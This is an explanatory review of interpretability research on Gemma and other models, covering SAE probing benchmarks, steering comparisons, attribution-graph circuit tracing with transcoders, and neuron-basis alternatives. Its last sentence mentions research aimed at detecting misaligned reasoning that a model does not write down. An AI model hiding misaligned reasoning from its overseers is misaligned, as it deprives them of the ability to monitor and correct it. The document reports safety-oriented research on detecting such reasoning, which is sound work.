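An SAE that beats other SAEs on a benchmark may still do worse than a method that uses no SAE. In a MATS project, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who already has ordinary classifiers gains anything by adding SAEs. The 113 datasets in sae-probes come from this project, and their tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to telling whether an athlete plays basketball.

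The team worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They also trained SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. This avoids crediting SAEs for wins that a user could not have predicted from the validation data.

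SAE probes were the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. The team had expected SAEs to help when data were poor, since a dictionary of meaningful concepts should make it easier to generalise from little evidence. But SAEs gave no average improvement with training sets as small as two examples, very unequal classes or up to half the labels wrong.

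Classifiers built on autoencoder latents did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Users could not have predicted this failure from the latent's label, "mentions of living rooms".

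Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain the result. The Anthropic team used each latent's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

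SAEs were more useful for looking at the data. The activations of one latent that fires on ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and those labels were often wrong. The team later found that logistic regression exposed the same errors. The SAE's advantage was mostly convenience, since Neuronpedia already had the examples and labels needed to understand the latent.

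### Steering

Prompting is an alternative to steering, because a user who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels at each of two layers per model. A language model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

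| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

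Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It still beat SAEs on both tasks, using 144 examples per concept.

The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused most of the SAEs' poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. A linear probe also detected concepts well but steered worse than SAEs did, so a direction that detects a concept well is often poor for steering the model towards it.

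Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers should choose latents by their effect on the output. To compute a latent's "output score", they strengthen the latent during one run of the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the model becomes to write one of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction should promote. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, output scores were near zero in the first half of the layers and high in the last third. Latents in early layers mostly tracked the input.

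One latent at layer 8, for example, fires on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent for hair, which scored 0.81, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B model and dropped latents with an output score below 0.1. The steering score reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. But their scores before filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they had sampled different instructions or because the rating model was inconsistent. At layer 31, this higher starting score accounts for three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench. The filtered averages also leave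 out every concept whose latent failed the test, so the filtering doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts. Prompting still scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) narrowed the gap with fine-tuning in *Steering LLMs?*, where they replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags users gave their Stack Exchange posts. They matched each tag to the latents that fired often in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the 11 forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels matter more than AxBench's results implied.

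The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. Stack Exchange tags are simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between tags and latents. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a user may not find one for a particular concept. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

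A concept may also need more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding the other latents of a split feature may help.

### Negative results at Google DeepMind, and a discovery

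Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who built Gemma Scope, also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks in 2025, announcing in the title that they were "deprioritising SAE research". According to Chanin, their findings on a safety-related probing task agreed with those of Kantamneni and colleagues and of AxBench. The company continued some work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

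In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted. The case for SAEs is stronger when the aim is to find out what a model represents. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024), another MATS project, used the Gemma Scope weights to study why models make things up. It found latents that indicate whether the model recognises a person, film or other entity. Steering with these latents could make the chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. This is evidence that something like a check on the model's own knowledge affects whether it answers. Researchers could train a linear probe to detect the same distinction, but only after someone had thought to collect examples of it.

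## Tracing a circuit in Gemma 2 2B

A single latent shows what the model represents at one layer. To learn how the model reaches an answer, a researcher has to connect latents across layers. Circuit tracing does this for one prompt at a time and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents contributed to which others and to the output.

SAEs are poorly suited to tracing circuits because MLPs sit between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent is typically a combination of many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one latent on a later one depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces the MLP with latents that each read one direction, apply one threshold and write one direction, so a researcher can work out the effect of one latent on another from the weights.

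Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in the Anthropic Fellows programme, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added it to the website. Anthropic had developed the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. The first Gemma graphs used Gemma Scope's transcoders, which had been a small part of that release. By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

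### From a prompt to a graph

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. Run the model and replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is whatever the prediction missed. With the error terms added, the model's output stays the same.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The paths between latents are then linear, so contributions add up.
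3. Compute an edge from each active latent, input token and error term to every later latent it can reach, and to the likeliest next tokens. The library takes the top ten tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Read the dashboards of the remaining latents and group those with a similar role into labelled "supernodes".
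6. Change the strengths of the latents in a group, run the model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, write the edge from latent $i$ to latent $j$ as

$$w_{ij} = a_i \; v_{in,j}^{\top} J_{ij}\, v_{out,i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $v_{out,i}$ is the direction it writes, and $v_{in,j}$ is the direction latent $j$ reads. $J_{ij}$ describes the frozen path between them, including any attention heads that carry the information to another token. The edge equals the strength of the source latent $i$ times a weight.

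Suppose a "Dallas" latent has a strength of 6 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 0.5, so the edge between them is 3.0. If the input token adds 1.2, error terms add 0.8 and other latents subtract 0.5, the Texas latent receives 4.5 in total, leaving out bias terms. Its threshold is 2, so it fires with a strength of 4.5. Without the Dallas latent, it would receive only 1.5, which is below the threshold, and its strength would be zero. Removing the Dallas latent therefore lowers the Texas latent's strength by 4.5, although the edge is only 3.0. An edge measures how much one latent contributed to another's input in a single run, so finding the effect of removing a latent requires an intervention.

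To prune the graph, the library converts each node's incoming edges to shares of their total size. The Dallas latent supplies 3.0 of 5.5, or 55%, of the input to the Texas latent. If the Texas latent supplies 20% of the input to "Austin", this path gives the Dallas latent an influence of 11% on the answer. Its total influence is the sum over all its paths to the answer. In Hanna and colleagues' example, pruning keeps the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence.

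### From Dallas to Austin

Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have learned to associate Dallas with Austin, or it may first infer that Dallas is in Texas, a state not named in the prompt.

The graph of this prompt on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* uses Gemma Scope's 16K transcoders. Its annotated version has a Texas group of six latents, all on the "Dallas" token, in layers 4 to 20. Another group, on the word "capital", has five latents in layers 1 to 15. On the final token, "is", four latents in layers 7 to 21 represent capital cities or promote the name of one. These groups suggest that the model looks up the state and then its capital. The model also seems to use a direct route from Dallas to Austin. In a 2025 review on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found such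 paths in a graph of a reworded prompt.

Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested the steps by steering the groups:

| Intervention | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California latent | Sacramento |

With Texas suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but it answered Albany, the capital of New York, instead of Austin. The proposed path predicts this result. A model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin should not have been affected in this way.

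Hanna and colleagues ran a stronger version with another set of transcoders. They took California latents from a graph about Oakland, raised them to ten times their original strength, and multiplied the Texas latents' strengths by −4. In their chart, which uses a slightly different wording of the prompt, Austin falls from 44.1% to 8.7% and Sacramento rises to 30.3%. These settings are extreme, since a latent's strength is never negative in normal use. The result shows that these directions can control the answer, but not how much the model relies on them at ordinary strengths.

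The team also used Gemma Scope's transcoders to trace the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and found separate groups of latents for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish latents to −2 times their original strength, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball.

### What a graph can miss

Error terms have no dashboards, so a path that starts in one has no explanation. The replacement score measures the share of influence that starts from input tokens rather than error terms. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives credit for nodes whose direct inputs are mostly latents or tokens.

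The review on Neuronpedia reports replacement scores for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) reports scores for Gemma 2 2B, using 426,000 latents that Piotrowski and Hanna trained. After Friedman and Song edited one fact in the model, graphs about that fact scored 0.47 on replacement and 0.85 on completeness. The edit lowered the scores by a median of about 0.3 and 0.06, so the unedited model probably scored near 0.8 and 0.9. Roughly a fifth of the influence would then come from error terms even in the unedited model. According to the review, error terms in many cases make up so much of a graph that they block the important circuits.

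Because attention is frozen, the Dallas graph also can't show why the attention heads at the final token attended to "Dallas", though it can show that information about Texas reached that token. If the hard part of a task is determining where to attend, the graph may omit the most interesting part of the computation.

Each graph also covers just one prompt, so a researcher can see how the model computes 57 + 39 without learning how it adds in general. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show latents that act like entries in a lookup table. The reviewers suspect that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because their training rewards accurate outputs but not preserving the shape of the representation.

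Labels depend on who does the tracing. On a prompt asking for the season after spring, a human annotator made a general group for seasons and times of year, while a language model made one called "say summer". Only the second label suggests that Gemma had already selected its answer.

Absorption and splitting make grouping harder because one step can be spread over many latents. For a word that rhymes with "bent", the reviewers saw separate latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en", "-es" and "-ent". They could not tell whether the model combines rough rules or the transcoder had split one rule. Absorption might also explain some of the direct paths from Dallas to Austin. If a "Dallas" latent has absorbed the Texas direction, the graph will show no Texas step on that path even though the model uses one.

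### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Gemma Scope's transcoders are per-layer, so each latent reads the input of one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder also reads at one layer, but it writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If the model strengthens "Texas" in several layers, a per-layer graph may need a latent for each layer, while a cross-layer graph may need only one. Cross-layer transcoders are larger, however. In a 26-layer model, they need 351 blocks of decoder weights, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders.

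The reviewers compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, using 260 prompts and roughly equal numbers of parameters. Cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores for the same number of active latents, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. The ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. Hanna and Piotrowski trained two sets of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, one with 426,000 latents and another with 2.5 million, which they used for the Sacramento experiment.

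A graph can have a good replacement score and still show the wrong steps. Using toy models with known mechanisms, Georg Lange and colleagues argued in 2026 that cross-layer transcoders are "incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". The sparsity penalty can create this incentive. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A single cross-layer latent for A can write the outputs for both B and C. The transcoder then needs fewer active latents and reconstructs every MLP just as well, but the graph shows C coming directly from A. Friedman and Song cite Lange and colleagues' work when describing this limitation of their own method.

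Hanna and colleagues' cross-layer graph for the Dallas prompt kept a Texas latent, which could have been lost this way. The per-layer graph also contained one, so this step does not depend on the choice of transcoder. When a step appears only in the per-layer graph, its absence from the cross-layer graph is weak evidence that the model skips it.

### Later studies of Gemma 2 2B

A person may need one to two hours to annotate a graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to do this. The model described each Gemma Scope latent from five excerpts and the tokens that latent promotes and suppresses, then grouped the descriptions. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 latents.

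They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model asked to pick out which text excerpts belonged to a group scored 82.1% on the automatic groups (made from each graph's 100 most influential latents) and 81.8% on the human ones, where chance is 50%. On a second test, picking out a group's latent from ten descriptions, the scores were 83.1% for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones, but this test favours the automatic method because that method uses the same kind of descriptions to form its groups.

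The stronger evidence comes from 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two others the latents were present but the method missed them, and in the last one the pruned graph contained no such latents. Setting such a group to zero tended to lower the probability of the right capital, and doubling it tended to raise it, even where the model had answered wrongly. These changes are much milder than multiplying by −4 or 10, so they are better evidence that the model normally uses the intermediate step.

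Results were poor on arithmetic: across about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had a name that described a mechanism, and most were named for digits or other tokens. The groups still scored 87% on the ten-description test in a sample of these graphs. As with labels for single latents, a group can score high because it is coherent, even if it explains nothing.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had another language model select ten for them to read. In one of the two interesting graphs, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "of the Flathead River", so it may have planned to mention a river. It may instead simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, and the team reports no intervention to test which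 explanation is right.

To find the latents that matter, Friedman and Song instead edited a fact in the model's weights, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compared the graphs before and after. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the latents in the later graph counted as new, and 14.0% remained after they filtered out changes no larger than those on prompts about unrelated subjects. For the Eiffel Tower, the latents that disappeared included one for the Louvre, and the new ones included latents for Caesar and for rival popes.

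They tested the selected latents on 24 edits by changing the latents' strengths in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of new latents raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of latents chosen by influence alone. The edit gave little or no advantage for suppressing the old answer. Another weakness of the method is that the replacement score fell only on prompts about the edited fact, so the transcoder describes the model worst on the prompts the researcher wants to study.

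He and colleagues tried to use graphs to detect errors in code. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 2B write programs, built a graph for each line with Gemma Scope's transcoders, and trained a classifier on statistics such as the number of active latents and the share of influence from error terms. The table gives the AUC for spotting wrong lines:

| Language | Classifier trained on the same language | Best result when trained on another language | Best baseline |
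|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The baselines, such as the model's confidence in its tokens, were not trained on labelled examples, which gave the graph classifier a large advantage. A linear probe on the same activations would have been a fairer baseline, especially given how well probes did against SAEs. The classifier also lost most of its accuracy on a new language, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' claim that errors have universal signatures. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. In one binary search program, setting a single latent to zero made the model write the correct `high = mid - 1` instead of `high = mid`, but one repaired bug is little evidence of how often this would work.

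### A return to neurons

All these methods are based on the idea that a model's own neurons are too hard to interpret, an assumption that several groups challenged in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they built a circuit-tracing method on those neurons. Neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, so a graph made of neurons needs no transcoder and no error terms for what a transcoder missed.

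The argument reached a wide audience in October through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

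Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic and its Fellows programme, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automatic description does not mention the name. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

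Patel and colleagues' direct comparison of transcoder latents and neurons on Gemma 2 2B offers some support for learned dictionaries. They ran their annotation method on both for the same 100 prompts about capitals, and it placed 60.2% of latents but only 21.6% of neurons in meaningful groups. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a Vermont group and the neuron graph did not. The percentages exaggerate the difference because the team deliberately kept about 148 neurons per graph but only 45 latents, and the extra neurons were weaker. The numbers placed in groups were similar, at 32 neurons and 27 latents. Even so, a reader of the neuron graph has to sort through many more nodes without a clear role.

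This may get worse as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A dense model can therefore need only a fraction of its neurons on each token and still use far too many for anyone to interpret.

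Anthropic's interpretability team, which invented attribution graphs, now gives full decomposition lower priority. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down.
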